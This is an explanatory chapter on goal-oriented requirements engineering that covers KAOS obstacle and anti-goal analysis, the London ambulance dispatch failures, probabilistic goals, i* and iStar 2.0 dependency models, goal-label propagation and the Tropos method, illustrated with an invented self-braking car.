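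Working backwards requires knowledge of how the responsible agent works. In their ambulance study, described below, van Lamsweerde and Letier could only negate the goal that the vehicle-location system reports positions accurately, because they had no information about the system's internals. They thought this was enough, because one can plan for a wrong position without knowing its cause. The internals of the car's detector are also unknown, although its developers can look for causes by testing. They may be able to plan for missed pedestrians, for example by adding a second sensor, without knowing the cause, but they probably need to know it to estimate how often the detector will miss pedestrians on a given road.

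### Ways of resolving an obstacle

Van Lamsweerde and Letier list strategies that remove an obstacle, make it rarer or limit its effects. The car examples in the table are invented.

| Strategy | What the engineer does | Example for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Goal substitution | Chooses another branch of the graph, without the obstructed goal | Find pedestrians by radar |
| Agent substitution | Makes another agent responsible | Leave braking in fog to the driver |
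| Prevention | Adds a goal that the obstacle never occurs | Wash the lens automatically |
| Weakening | Rewrites the goal to exclude the obstructed cases | Promise braking in clear weather only |
| Domain transformation | Changes the surroundings | Light the crossings |
| Reduction | Gives people a reason to avoid the obstacle | Lower the insurance premium for serviced cars |
| Restoration | Adds a goal that the original goal soon holds again | Clear a dirty lens within seconds |
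| Mitigation | Adds a goal that limits the consequences | Limit speed while the lens is dirty |
| Doing nothing | Accepts the obstacle | Ignore a single raindrop |

Weakening a goal changes only a sentence, but it makes other goals harder to meet. Van Lamsweerde and Letier take the goal that an ambulance sent to an incident eventually arrives there, and the obstacle that it breaks down on the way. The weakened goal covers only ambulances that don't break down before they arrive. The top-level goal still requires somebody to reach the patient, so the neighbouring goal must become stronger and guarantee that the dispatcher eventually sends an ambulance that won't break down. Limiting a car's braking goal to clear weather has the same effect. Somebody else must keep pedestrians safe in fog, or the carmaker must admit that the top-level goal no longer covers pedestrians in those conditions.

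The right strategy depends on how likely the obstacle is and how much harm it does, but van Lamsweerde and Letier do not cover how to estimate either. They advise against choosing a strategy early, because an obstacle may turn out to obstruct other goals too. They also warn that a goal added to resolve one obstacle may conflict with goals already in the graph.

### The London ambulance failures

The London Ambulance Service's computer-aided dispatch system failed in October 1992 and again in November. Van Lamsweerde and Letier reconstructed a goal graph for the system from the official inquiry's report, derived obstacles to the bottom-level goals, and compared them with what had gone wrong.

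One of these goals was for an ambulance sent to an incident at most eleven minutes away to arrive within eleven minutes. A pattern led them to ask what must stay true along the way, and they found two conditions. The ambulance must remain assigned to the incident, and it must keep getting closer. The first fails if somebody cancels the order or changes the destination, or if the crew confuses two locations. The second fails if the ambulance breaks down, gets stuck in traffic or gets lost, perhaps because the crew doesn't know the area. The second condition is too strict, since an ambulance that waits ten seconds at a red light can still arrive in time. A formal derivation doesn't expose this kind of mistake, because it takes the domain properties as given.

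Crews working in unfamiliar areas were a real problem. The service had once allocated ambulances within geographic divisions. The system that failed allocated them across all of London, and the redesigned system brought the divisions back.

Another obstacle was that a crew could read an order printed at the ambulance station and take a different ambulance from the one the software had chosen. Van Lamsweerde and Letier attribute many of the reported failures to a poor resolution of this obstacle, and they list several better ones. The crew could tell the radio operator, who would correct the record, or a device could stop an ambulance from leaving without an order. The printed order could omit the address, which would then appear only on the terminal inside the right ambulance, although this is risky if terminals tend to break down. Or the software could name only the station and let the crew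 choose the vehicle.

The derived obstacles covered the problems that occurred in the two failures, notably those in which the software's records didn't match reality, as well as many that could have occurred but did not. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the goal graph came from a report written to explain those same failures. Nobody knows whether engineers working in 1991 would have written down the right goals and domain properties. Because the list also includes many problems that didn't happen, it is useful only if somebody can decide which ones are worth paying to address.

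A separate comparison supports the method a little more. Potts had informally found 17 obstacles for a meeting scheduler, and van Lamsweerde and Letier used the method to derive all 17 and about a dozen more, though they already knew his list. They thank a colleague for spotting an error in one of the ambulance derivations, so engineers who work through the logic by hand can expect to make mistakes.

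### Goals met most of the time

Deciding which obstacles are worth spending money on requires numbers. Few real goals are absolute, so a mine operator, for example, may accept flooding in one working shift out of a thousand. Van Lamsweerde reports that several industrial projects suffered because they lacked a simple and precise way to reason about goals that a system meets in only a certain percentage of cases.

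Letier and van Lamsweerde (2004), in *Reasoning about Partial Goal Satisfaction for Requirements and Design Engineering*, criticise the usual practice of scoring goals and adding up the weighted scores. Nobody can say what a score of 0.7 for "fast intervention" measures, and nobody can check a weight of 3 for fast mobilisation or 5 for closeness, even after the system is running.

They attach measurable quantities to a goal instead. A quality variable is something that varies from case to case, such as the time between the first report of an incident and the arrival of an ambulance. An objective function is a figure computed from it that the designers want to raise or lower, with a target. For the London service the figures were:

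| Objective function | Target | Level at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Share of incidents reached within 8 minutes | 50% | 35% |
| Share of incidents reached within 14 minutes | 95% | 80% |

Each share is a proportion of all reported incidents. The engineer has to state this, because the same service would score differently if she counted only daytime calls.

Engineers then relate the quality variables of a goal to those of its subgoals. For example, response time is mobilisation time plus travel time. Suppose, with invented figures, that the service mobilises an ambulance within 3 minutes in 95% of incidents and that the journey takes at most 11 minutes in 95%. At most 10% of incidents miss either limit, so the service reaches at least 90% within 14 minutes. The true share may be higher, because a quick mobilisation can make up for a slow journey. But meeting the 95% target for each subgoal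 does not guarantee the 95% target for the parent goal. For a closer estimate, the engineer needs to know how the two times vary and whether they tend to be long together, as they might on a busy night.

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde (2013), in *Assessing requirements-related risks through probabilistic goals and obstacles*, add probabilities to obstacle analysis, having found that existing techniques gave little support for assessing risk. The engineer estimates how often the most detailed obstacles occur, uses these estimates to calculate how often each bottom-level goal fails, and carries the result up the goal graph to compare it with the rate that stakeholders require.

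An invented example for the braking car shows the calculation. Consider every crossing at which a pedestrian is in danger, and suppose that 10% of these crossings are in fog. The detector misses 20% of pedestrians in fog and 1% in clear weather. The overall share of missed pedestrians is

0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.020 + 0.009 = 0.029

The car therefore misses 2.9% of the pedestrians it should brake for, or 29 in a thousand. If the carmaker requires detection in 99.9% of cases, it allows one miss in a thousand. Fog causes 20 of the 29 misses, but even a perfect fog detector would leave the other 9, all in clear weather. Weakening the goal to exclude fog would not meet the requirement either, because the car would still fail at 1% of the remaining crossings, ten times the limit.

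The inputs are estimates, and *Handling Knowledge Uncertainty in Risk-Based Requirements Engineering*, a later paper by Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, deals with how uncertain such estimates are. In the car example, the car misses about 2% of pedestrians if fog covers 5% of crossings and 4.8% if fog covers 20%, so it is far from the target either way. But a different estimate of fog could change the order of repairs. If only 3% of crossings were foggy, clear weather would cause more of the misses than fog.

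Making the goal probabilistic also changes what an engineer can conclude from one accident. A single miss violates the detector's original accuracy goal but is compatible with a goal of 99.9%, so she has to count misses over many crossings. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below one in a thousand, she would need about 3,000 independent crossings without a miss. The probabilistic goal is more realistic about what the detector can do, but it makes it harder to show from any particular collision that the detector failed to meet its requirement.

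### Giving the attacker a goal graph

The calculation assumes that nobody deliberately sets up the situation the car meets. A poster of a pedestrian may fool the detector so rarely that the carmaker decides to do nothing about it, but that decision is wrong if somebody carries a poster to the roadside to stop the car and rob the driver.

*Elaborating Security Requirements by Construction of Intentional Anti-Models* (van Lamsweerde, 2004) gives the example of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Engineers analysing it might overlook the possibility that several planes hit neighbouring buildings at almost the same time, or rate it as extremely unlikely. They would reach a different conclusion if the model included terrorists who wanted it to happen. Van Lamsweerde therefore adds attackers to the model as agents with their own goals, which he calls anti-goals, and gives them a goal graph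 like the system's.

His main example is an online bank. One of its security goals is that no unauthorised person knows both the number and the PIN of an account. The engineer negates this goal to get an anti-goal, then asks who would benefit from it, such as a thief or the bank's own quality-assurance team. She asks why a thief would want the number and PIN, which leads up to the anti-goal of stealing money and from there to other ways of stealing it. Then she asks how the thief could get the number and PIN. She stops when each remaining anti-goal is either something the attacker can do by himself (an anti-requirement) or a condition of the bank's software that lets him succeed (a vulnerability).

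Asking "how?" gives two answers here. A thief who knows an account number can try different PINs until one fits, and a thief who has picked a PIN can try different account numbers. Banks usually block the first method by limiting the number of attempts, often to three. The limit doesn't stop the second method, because the thief tries only one PIN on each account. If PINs have four digits and customers choose them evenly, about one account in 10,000 will match. Security researchers had already reported a real attack that corresponds to the second method. The bank therefore needs two new goals, one to prevent repeated PIN checks on an account and one to prevent repeated account checks for a PIN.

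Several countermeasures carry over from ordinary obstacle analysis, and others apply the KAOS realisability test in reverse. The engineer repairs a lack of monitorability or controllability in the system's own model but deliberately creates it in the attacker's model. For example, she can make a vulnerability impossible for the attacker to observe, or remove his control over a step he needs.

Anti-goals differ from the other goals in a KAOS model because the attacker, here the thief, wants them. The brake controller, by contrast, needn't want the goals it is responsible for. The engineer uses the thief's goals to predict what he will try, which is close to Dennett's intentional stance. Van Lamsweerde's definition of the attacker's knowledge is simple, though, and applies equally to a program. An agent believes something if it is stored in the agent's memory, and knows it if it is also true.

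### What the engineer assumes about the attacker

To build the graph, the engineer has to assume who the attackers are, what they want, and what they can observe and do. Van Lamsweerde's examples of attackers' abilities include guessing, eavesdropping, breaking codes, impersonating others and planting cookies in a browser.

An error about motives does less damage than an error about abilities. If the bank's software does not allow repeated checks of account numbers, it stops a thief and a bored student equally well. Motives still matter because they guide the search for attacks. An engineer who considers only thieves will ask how somebody could steal money, and may never ask how somebody could lock customers out of their accounts. The limit of three attempts, meant to stop thieves, makes that easy, because anyone who knows an account number can enter three wrong PINs and block its owner.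 Van Lamsweerde's method calls for a new round of analysis after each countermeasure where necessary, but he does not specify when the rounds should end.

An attack usually exposes an assumption that underrates the attacker's abilities. If the bank keeps good logs, the engineer can find the step she had modelled as impossible and correct the model. An assumption that overrates the attacker may never be discovered, because its only effects are money spent on defences and customers annoyed by them. A year without known attacks doesn't show whether the assumption was right, since the defences may have worked, nobody may have tried, or somebody may have succeeded unnoticed.

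By 2004 van Lamsweerde had only four case studies of the method, including the bank. In an online CD shop, the analysis found weaknesses that attackers were already known to have used. Order numbers were easy to guess and appeared in the web address of the tracking page. In a shop that used a separate payment company, the engineer negated an ordinary business goal, that the shop sends only goods customers have paid for, and from there found a way to get goods without paying. None of the standard security goals had supplied that starting point. As with the ambulances, the evidence mostly shows that the method can reproduce known failures.

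### Insiders, permission and trust

Attackers may also be people whom the system already relies on. Van Lamsweerde contrasts his method with an extension of i* by Liu, Yu and Mylopoulos, which starts from the parties in the system and considers which of them might attack it. He sees its strength as tracing a weakness from one dependent party to the next, but notes that it finds only insiders and does not model their malicious goals explicitly. He also says that his own method still lacked models of trust.

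Secure Tropos, a security extension of the Tropos method, is built around trust. Its models separate relations that a plain goal model runs together:

- **Owning** a goal or a resource means having the right to decide who may pursue or use it.
- **Permitting** means passing some of that right to another party.
- **Delegating** means passing on the work of achieving a goal or supplying a resource.
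- **Trusting** means expecting that the other party will do the work, or that it will not misuse the permission.

Suppose the driver owns the frames that the braking car stores and permits the carmaker to use them to investigate accidents. The carmaker delegates storage to a contractor that is able to store the frames and has agreed to do so. The engineer must still check whether the contractor's permission traces back to the driver, and whether the driver trusts the contractor or only the carmaker. A contractor that sells the frames to an insurer may still store them perfectly, so a model containing only goals and responsibilities would show nothing wrong.

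An engineer who finds a delegation without trust can choose another contractor or add monitoring. Monitoring works only if the carmaker can observe what the contractor does with the frames. Checking the original files won't reveal copying, because copying leaves them unchanged.

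## i*: actors that depend on one another and may not deliver

A carmaker that hands its stored frames to a contractor depends on a company that may do something else with them. Dependencies like this are the basic unit of the modelling language i* (pronounced "i-star"). The name stands for distributed intentionality, because every party in a model has its own goals.

Yu's doctoral thesis, *Modelling Strategic Relationships for Process Reengineering*, begins with an example from health insurance. A flow diagram can show that a doctor sends the insurer a treatment plan before she treats a patient, and that the insurer's claims manager then asks for a medical opinion on the plan, but not why they take these steps. The doctor wants the insurer to pay her, and the claims manager wants to prevent unnecessary treatment. Somebody who redesigns the process without knowing this may remove a step that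 protects the doctor or the claims manager.

KAOS also records reasons, but Yu objects that methods with system-wide goals treat requirements work as design from scratch. Insurers, doctors and patients already have working arrangements, and some of their goals conflict.

### Who relies on whom, and for what

An actor in i* is any active party that the modeller treats as having a choice, such as a person, a company, a device or a program. A Strategic Dependency model is a network of actors joined by dependencies. In each dependency, one actor (the depender) relies on another (the dependee) for something (the dependum). This lets the depender achieve something that it couldn't achieve alone, or couldn't achieve as well, but also makes it vulnerable, because the dependee may fail to deliver.

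A dependency differs from a flow because it makes the recipient vulnerable. A cashier who receives information about a customer's credit but would be no worse off without it doesn't depend on it.

i* has four types of dependency, which differ in who makes the decisions when a problem comes up. Yu illustrates them with a car owner and a repair shop.

| Type | What the owner wants from the shop | Who decides |
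|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Just get it fixed" | The shop chooses how |
| Task | Raise the engine's idle setting | The owner has already chosen how, and needn't say why |
| Resource | A replacement car | Nobody, because no question is left open |
| Softgoal | Have it fixed economically | The shop suggests ways and the owner picks one |

In the last case, the owner and the shop have not agreed beforehand on what "economically" means. If the engine keeps stalling, the shop might propose overhauling the carburettor, or raising the idle setting as a stopgap. The owner decides what counts as economical by accepting one of these proposals.

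Even a task dependency leaves the dependee some freedom, because no description of a task covers every detail. The dependee may also decide that something else matters more. A doctor who tells a patient to take a medicine four times a day, two hours after meals, still depends on the patient to do so.

To identify the type of a dependency, a modeller therefore has to find out which side would handle a problem, because a diagram of who sends what to whom doesn't show this.

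### How much a failure would hurt

Yu grades dependencies by strength, using the notion of a routine, which is one particular way in which an actor can get something done.

- **Open:** if the dependum fails, part of a routine fails, and the consequences aren't serious.
- **Committed:** if the dependum fails, the whole routine fails.
- **Critical:** if the dependum fails, every routine that the actor knows for that purpose fails.

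A depender with a critical dependency has reason to look beyond the dependee to the parties the dependee relies on, and so on down the chain.

The modeller grades the dependee's side separately. A dependee with an open dependency claims only that it can deliver. A committed dependee will try its best to deliver, for instance by making sure its own dependencies will hold.

An actor can limit its vulnerability in several ways. It can enforce the dependency if the dependee needs something from it in return, as a doctor needs patients to come back. It can have assurance, which is evidence beyond the dependee's word, such as knowing that delivery is in the dependee's interest. Or it can insure itself by using a second source, as a patient does by getting a second opinion.

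Yu applies these ideas to two ways of organising health insurance. In the first, the insurer pays doctors after treatment. Doctors want quick payment, but the insurer improves its cash flow by paying late, and the claims manager needs nothing from the doctors. In the second, the insurer must approve treatment in advance. A patient's condition may get worse while waiting for approval and cost the insurer more, so the insurer also wants quick decisions. This makes the doctors better off, even though nobody has promised them anything.

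The thesis also states in logic what a depender has to believe. Let A(y, q) mean that actor y has a routine for achieving q, let C(y, x, q) mean that y is committed to x to achieve q, and let W(x, q) mean that q is workable for x, which is to say that x judges it would work out. Delegation relies on two statements:

- A(y, q) ∧ C(y, x, q) → W(y, q)
- W(y, q) ∧ C(y, x, q) → W(x, q)

If the repair shop knows how to fix the car and has committed itself to the owner, the repair is workable for the shop. The shop's commitment then makes the repair workable for the owner too, even if the owner doesn't know how to fix cars.

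These formulas resemble the KAOS entailments but support a weaker conclusion, because having a routine doesn't guarantee success and "workable" is a judgement made before anyone has acted. Yu treats both formulas as beliefs that the depender may have to justify, not as axioms, because a modeller describes parties that already exist and can't require them to satisfy the first formula, as a designer could with the artificial agents she builds.

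### Roles and the agents that play them

In KAOS, any active part of a system is an agent. In i*, the general term is "actor", and an **agent** is an actor with a concrete existence, such as a named person or an installed program. A **role** is a function that different agents can take on, such as treating patients or sending bills. Yu's thesis also includes the **position**, a set of roles that one agent usually fills, such as the job of claims manager.

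A dependency attached to a role applies to whoever plays that role, while one attached to an agent stays with the agent. For example, the requirement that a chief surgeon have certain qualifications belongs to the position, but the medical degree belongs to the person, who keeps it when changing jobs. Separating a party from its roles and positions also exposes conflicts between the roles that one agent plays. Yu warns that each role gives only a partial picture, which can mislead a modeller about what the whole party will do.

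### The braking car as a network of actors

The KAOS model of the braking car contained the parties that act while the car is moving, but an i* model can also include parties that are never near the road. The car and the dependencies below are invented examples.

| Depender | Dependee | Dependum | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Manufacturer | The car brakes for pedestrians in its path | goal |
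| Driver | Manufacturer | Few needless stops | softgoal |
| Manufacturer | Driver | Clean the lens as the manual describes | task |
| Manufacturer | Detector | The detector reports pedestrians in the frames | goal |
| Manufacturer | Data supplier | Labelled pictures | resource |
| Data supplier | Manufacturer | Payment | resource |
| Manufacturer | Regulator | Approval to sell the car | resource |
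| Regulator | Manufacturer | Test results | resource |

Some of these dependencies run both ways. The regulator can insist on test results because the manufacturer needs its approval, and the manufacturer can withhold payment from a supplier that doesn't deliver. But the detector needs nothing that the manufacturer could threaten to withhold, so the manufacturer can only seek assurance, by testing the detector, or insurance, by adding a radar.

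People can also dispute the type given to each row. Treating the labelled pictures as a resource implies that no decisions about them remain. But the supplier's staff have to decide whether a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian, and the detector will learn their answer. If the manufacturer writes labelling rules, the row becomes a task dependency, though the staff will still meet cases that the rules don't cover. If the manufacturer wants pictures of the kinds of people the car will meet, it has a softgoal dependency as well, and should expect to discuss with the supplier what is enough.

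Distinguishing roles from agents lets the modeller see a risk that is missing from the KAOS graph. The manufacturer needs some pictures to train the detector and others to test it, so she draws two roles, a supplier of training pictures and a supplier of test pictures. When she adds the agents, she finds that one company plays both roles, so the test results may be less independent as evidence about the detector than the diagram of roles suggested.

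Suppose this company's staff never mark wheelchair users as pedestrians. The detector learns from the training pictures to ignore them, and its misses on the test pictures are marked as correct. The test results look good, and the regulator approves the car. The regulator therefore depends, through the manufacturer, on a company that needs nothing from it. The regulator cannot enforce that dependency directly and may not know the company exists.

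In the KAOS graph, the detector is responsible for image ⇒ ◊≤d2 report. The graph can satisfy entailment, minimality and consistency without including the company, which neither monitors nor controls anything while the car is driving. An engineer could use KAOS to find the problem by building a separate model of how the manufacturer develops and tests its cars and making the company responsible for a goal about the pictures. She might also find it by asking why the detector misses wheelchair users, if she knew that it did. Nothing in the first graph would lead her to do either. In the i* model, she finds the company by following the regulator's dependency on test results one step further.

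The problem is easy to fix once somebody has noticed it. The manufacturer can buy its test pictures elsewhere, or the regulator can supply pictures of its own.

### Inside one actor

A Strategic Dependency model does not show an actor's reasons. A Strategic Rationale model adds them by showing the goals, tasks, resources and softgoals inside one or more actors. Means-ends links connect a goal to the different tasks that would achieve it, and task-decomposition links connect a task to what it requires. A dependency can then start from the particular element that needs outside help.

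In Yu's insurance example, a claims manager has to approve treatments, which requires someone to assess each one. She can give the assessment to a clerk or do it herself. If she does it herself, she must check the patient's policy and judge whether the treatment is medically appropriate. She can make that judgement from records of past claims or ask a medical assessor. Asking the assessor works against her softgoal of a quick answer, because she has to pass the file to someone else.

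The manufacturer's choice about pictures has the same form. Its goal is to have training pictures, and the two means are buying them and recording them with its own test cars. Buying is cheaper, but recording would end its reliance on the supplier. The modeller links both options to softgoals such as low cost and independence. They don't need to describe every step of either option, because an i* model includes only what somebody considers important enough to affect a goal.

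The modeller can also record a belief, such as the claims manager's belief that she knows enough medicine to judge a treatment. In *Social Modeling and i\**, Yu distinguishes a belief from a goal because the actor doesn't try to make a belief come true. If the belief turns out to be false, the modeller should re-examine the decisions that relied on it.

In the thesis, evaluating a routine means checking whether the actor has one, whether each part of it is workable, whether it does well enough on the softgoals, and whether its assumptions are believable. Doing "well enough" is a matter of judgement, so a later calculation on such models can't be fully automated.

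### What iStar 2.0 simplified

Yu left parts of i* open, and researchers extended it in many directions. Newcomers then found it hard to learn, and teachers had no shared version to teach. The *iStar 2.0 Language Guide* (Dalpiaz, Franch and Horkoff, 2016) set out a common core after two years of discussion among i* researchers.

| Yu's thesis | iStar 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Softgoal | Quality |
| Agent, role and position | Agent and role |
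| Open, committed and critical dependencies | No strengths |
| Separate means-ends and task-decomposition links | One refinement link, either AND or inclusive OR |
| Beliefs | No beliefs |

A quality is an attribute for which an actor wants some level of achievement, and the modeller may state that level precisely or leave it vague. "Few needless stops" and "at most one needless stop in 10,000 kilometres" are both qualities, but only the first is a softgoal. In a quality dependency, the dependee chooses how to satisfy the quality, whereas Yu's softgoal dependency gave the depender the final decision.

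Dropping the strengths removes a useful warning, because a manufacturer with one possible supplier can then have the same dependencies on the diagram as a manufacturer with three. A reader may be able to recover the difference from the refinements, since a goal with only one branch has no alternative if that branch fails. This works only if the modeller has drawn every alternative the manufacturer knows about.

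Four kinds of contribution link describe how one element affects a quality. Make and Break provide sufficient evidence for and against the quality, and Help and Hurt provide weak evidence for and against it. Dalpiaz and colleagues left some harder questions for later versions, including when a model is finished and what a goal is.

### Passing labels through a graph

Once a modeller has drawn the goals and their links, she can see what follows from a choice by labelling the elements at the bottom and having a program work out labels for the rest.

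*Reasoning with Goal Models* (Giorgini, Mylopoulos and colleagues, 2002) gives one set of rules. Every goal has one value for the evidence that it is satisfied and another for the evidence that it is denied. Each value is none, partial or full, so a goal can have evidence on both sides. The links +, −, ++ and −− work much like Help, Hurt, Make and Break.

| Link | Evidence for the target | Evidence against the target |
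|---|---|---|
| AND | The lowest evidence for any subgoal | The highest evidence against any subgoal |
| OR | The highest evidence for any subgoal | The lowest evidence against any subgoal |
| + | Evidence for the source, but at most partial | Evidence against the source, but at most partial |
| − | Evidence against the source, but at most partial | Evidence for the source, but at most partial |
| ++ | Evidence for the source | Evidence against the source |
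| −− | Evidence against the source | Evidence for the source |

If several links lead to the same goal, it takes the highest value it receives for satisfaction and the highest for denial. The last four links also have one-way versions. In a model of the American car market, Giorgini and colleagues treat higher sales at General Motors as evidence against higher sales at Toyota. But if General Motors fails to sell more, that doesn't mean Toyota has sold more, so the link applies only when the General Motors goal is satisfied.

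A small graph for the manufacturer shows the rules at work. Its links are:

- "Training pictures obtained" is an OR of "supplier delivers pictures" and "own cars record pictures".
- "Car ready for sale" is an AND of "training pictures obtained" and "regulator accepts test results".
- "Regulator accepts test results" has a + link to "drivers trust the braking".
- "Car brakes on the first report" has a − link to "drivers trust the braking", because it leads to more needless stops.
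- "Drivers trust the braking" has a + link to "customers buy the next model".

The modeller provides the first four rows of the next table, and the program calculates the rest. In this invented example, the supplier has delivered, the manufacturer has decided against recording its own pictures, the regulator has accepted some of the results, and the car will brake on a single report.

| Element | Evidence for | Evidence against | Label |
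|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier delivers pictures | full | none | satisfied |
| Own cars record pictures | none | full | denied |
| Regulator accepts test results | partial | none | partly satisfied |
| Car brakes on the first report | full | none | satisfied |
| Training pictures obtained | full | none | satisfied |
| Car ready for sale | partial | none | partly satisfied |
| Drivers trust the braking | partial | partial | conflict |
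| Customers buy the next model | partial | partial | conflict |

In the first pass, the program finds that the training pictures are available, since an OR needs only one satisfied branch. It also marks the conflict over drivers' trust, which has partial support from the regulator and partial evidence against it from the early braking. In the second pass, "car ready for sale" gets a partial label, the lower of full and partial, and the conflict moves up to "customers buy the next model". A third pass changes nothing, so the program stops.

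Giorgini and colleagues prove that the procedure stops after at most 6n + 1 passes for n goals, which is 49 passes here. In their experiments it generally needed only a few. They also prove that it finds exactly the labels that follow from the rules. These proofs do not show that the links in the model are correct.

Under the rules, a goal with evidence both for and against it is in weak conflict, or in strong conflict if both values are full. The rules can't resolve a conflict, because values can rise during the calculation but never fall. If the modeller added ten more + links to drivers' trust, the evidence for it would still be partial, and the evidence against it would remain. A person might instead judge that ten modest reasons outweigh one complaint.

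A human has to judge at this point. Horkoff and Yu (2009), in *Evaluating Goal Achievement in Enterprise Modeling*, criticise automated procedures for limiting how far users can intervene, and propose an interactive one in which the modeller adds what she knows during the evaluation. Their *Framework for Analysis of Agent-Goal Models* includes the handling of such judgements in the method. Suppose the modeller knows from road trials that drivers forgive an occasional needless stop. She replaces the conflict over drivers' trust with "partly satisfied", and the program then labels "customers buy the next model" partly satisfied too. Someone who hasn't seen the trials might decide the opposite. By Yu's definition of a softgoal, the drivers should make the final judgement, so a modeller at the manufacturer who decides alone is guessing for them.

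*Simple and Minimum-Cost Satisfiability for Goal Models* (2004) works in the other direction, starting from the labels a modeller wants at the top and looking for the lowest-cost labels at the bottom that would produce them.

Both directions share a weakness that matters especially for i*. Liaskos, Khan and Mylopoulos point out in *Modeling and Reasoning about Uncertainty in Goal Models* that analysis methods often assume every attempted task succeeds. In the example, the modeller labelled "Supplier delivers pictures" as "satisfied" because she assumed the pictures were good. If they include no wheelchair users, she should have chosen a different label, but no rule would have identified the error.

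### Why Yu ascribes goals from outside

Readers may reasonably question whether a modeller can attribute goals to a claims manager, let alone to a detector. Yu defends the practice by assuming that the social world is largely unknowable and uncontrollable, so nobody can write down in advance everything its actors will do. But their behaviour isn't random. A modeller who attributes motives to them can describe what they are trying to achieve without specifying each action, and then reason about which arrangements they would prefer.

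Yu attributes rationality to actors from outside, so that analysts can reason about their behaviour, without asserting that they are intrinsically rational. He accepts that the resulting model is incomplete and "may well be inaccurate". The modeller also chooses the boundaries of an actor, and may draw a work group as one actor, as several people, or as people together with their tools. She could likewise draw the braking car as one actor or draw the detector separately.

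In *Agent-Oriented Modelling*, Yu makes a different case for software agents, programs that choose their own actions. He compares them with the actors in a requirements model.

| | Software agent, modelled in order to build it | Actor in the world, modelled in order to understand it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | An ability that programmers must create | A fact about the world that earlier models left out |
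| Goals | May be data inside the program that generate its behaviour | Ascribed from outside, with no assumption about the mechanism |
| Rationality | A rule that programmers build in | An assumption that lets the modeller draw inferences |

"This program has the goal of avoiding collisions" can therefore mean two different things. If it describes a software agent's design, a programmer can look for the goal in the program. The same statement about an actor in an i* model isn't false just because the program contains no such goal. The brake controller in the example has no stored goal, only a rule that sends a command after a report, but a modeller may still draw it as an actor.

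Yu suggests that when different companies design and run the programs in a shared system, the richer social notions may apply to the programs as well. Each company can read the goals stored in its own program but has to treat the others' programs as it would treat strangers.

### Whose goal it is, and what would refute it

A critic might say that a machine's goal is only its designer's goal. Missing a pedestrian harms the manufacturer and, far more seriously, the pedestrian, but not the detector. On this view, the modeller should replace the detector's goals with the manufacturer's.

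Part of this objection does not apply to Yu's position, because he claims nothing about the detector's inner life. Modelling the detector as a separate actor is still useful, since it may not do what its designer wanted. iStar 2.0 requires the depender and the dependee to be different actors, so a modeller who merged the detector with the manufacturer could not show the manufacturer's dependency on the detector, which is one of the manufacturer's greatest vulnerabilities. The designer's goal can also be hard to identify. The manufacturer wanted a detector that reports pedestrians, but in practice the supplier's staff decided who counted as a pedestrian.

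The objection is stronger when the machine is the depender. A dependency in i* is supposed to make the depender vulnerable, and Yu's strategic actors care about the opportunities and risks in their relationships. The brake controller can't work properly without the detector's reports, but it has no interests that a false report could damage. Commitment fits machines equally badly, because a committed dependee makes sure that its own dependencies will hold, and the detector does nothing about a dirty lens unless somebody has programmed it to. A careful modeller can keep machines as dependees and trace each of their outgoing dependencies to a person or organisation that would bear the loss if the dependency failed.

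Another objection is that an actor's behaviour may never count as evidence against the model. Yu writes that the analyst should not rule out any behaviour of an actor, and that an actor's interests and dependencies provide hints about its behaviour but no guarantees. If every behaviour is compatible with the model, none could show that the model is wrong. Dennett, by contrast, required an ascribed goal to be useful for prediction. Yu's thesis suggests checking a model by querying it and seeing whether the answers match intuition, which is a poor test if the modeller's intuition produced the model.

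Much of an i* model can still be shown to be false without settling what the actors really want, because it consists of claims about dependencies. A modeller who marks the manufacturer's dependency on its data supplier as critical claims that the manufacturer knows no other way to get pictures. She was wrong if the manufacturer replaces the supplier within a month. She may also claim that payment gives the manufacturer a hold over the supplier, which is false if the manufacturer keeps paying through years of bad pictures.

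The ascribed goals are harder to test, but the modeller can still test those of people and companies. She can show them the diagram and ask whether it is right. She can also predict a choice before they make it. If she ascribes to the supplier the goal of producing pictures cheaply, she should expect it to photograph easy scenes when the contract pays by the picture. If it spends its own money on rare scenes instead, she can make the model fit by adding a goal, such as a good reputation, but she should count the need for that change against the model.

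Neither method works for the detector. Nobody can ask it whether the diagram is right, and it doesn't choose between a low-effort way and a careful way of reporting pedestrians. The goal ascribed to it only marks which outputs count as failures, and the KAOS formula already does that.

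## Tropos: carrying goals from the model into a running program

An i* diagram can give the braking car's controller a goal that appears nowhere in its code. Tropos is a development method built on i*. Its designers wanted goals to last from the first diagram to the finished program. Bresciani, Perini and colleagues described it in detail in *Tropos* (2004). They object that engineers who start from goals and then draw ordinary class diagrams must translate the goals into classes and methods. If the finished program is to consist of software agents, a programmer then has to put the goals back in. Tropos instead uses the same few concepts, such as actor, goal, belief and plan (its word for an i* task), in all five phases of development.

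### From a citizen's goal to a plan in code

Bresciani and colleagues illustrate the phases with a simplified version of a real project, a website with information from museums and exhibitions for the government of Trentino in northern Italy.

In the early requirements phase, engineers model people and organisations before the new software exists. For example, a citizen has the goal of finding cultural information. She can visit museums in person or use cultural websites, and the model shows these options as two branches of an OR-refinement. Using websites requires internet access and a website that is available and easy to use, and she depends on the government for these. Bresciani and colleagues stress that stakeholders, rather than the design team, decide what the stakeholders' goals are.

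In late requirements, the engineers add the planned website to the diagram as another actor, and the citizen now depends on it directly for her goal. Inside the new actor, her goal leads to the goal of searching for information, which any of four plans can meet: searching by theme, place, keyword or period. To search by theme, the website needs a form from the citizen specifying the theme. It also needs the museums to describe what information they have and to answer queries.

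In architectural design, the engineers divide the website into smaller actors. For a search by theme, one actor classifies the theme, another searches the sources, another combines the results and another deals with the user. The engineers list what each actor must be able to do, then distribute these capabilities among software agents. The agents need not match the actors. For example, the actor that classifies themes also receives the citizen's form, but the engineers gave that job to an agent called Query Handler instead of the one called Classifier. Query Handler also takes over capabilities from two other actors.

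During detailed design, the developers draw the messages that the agents exchange and the steps of each capability. When results arrive, the user-interface agent compares them with patterns stored in its beliefs, then stores and displays either the results or an empty set.

In the last phase, implementation, Bresciani and colleagues use JACK, an agent language built on Java. The comparison step becomes a JACK plan called EvaluateQueryResults. Its code declares the arrival of results as the triggering event, and the rest is a few nested if-statements.

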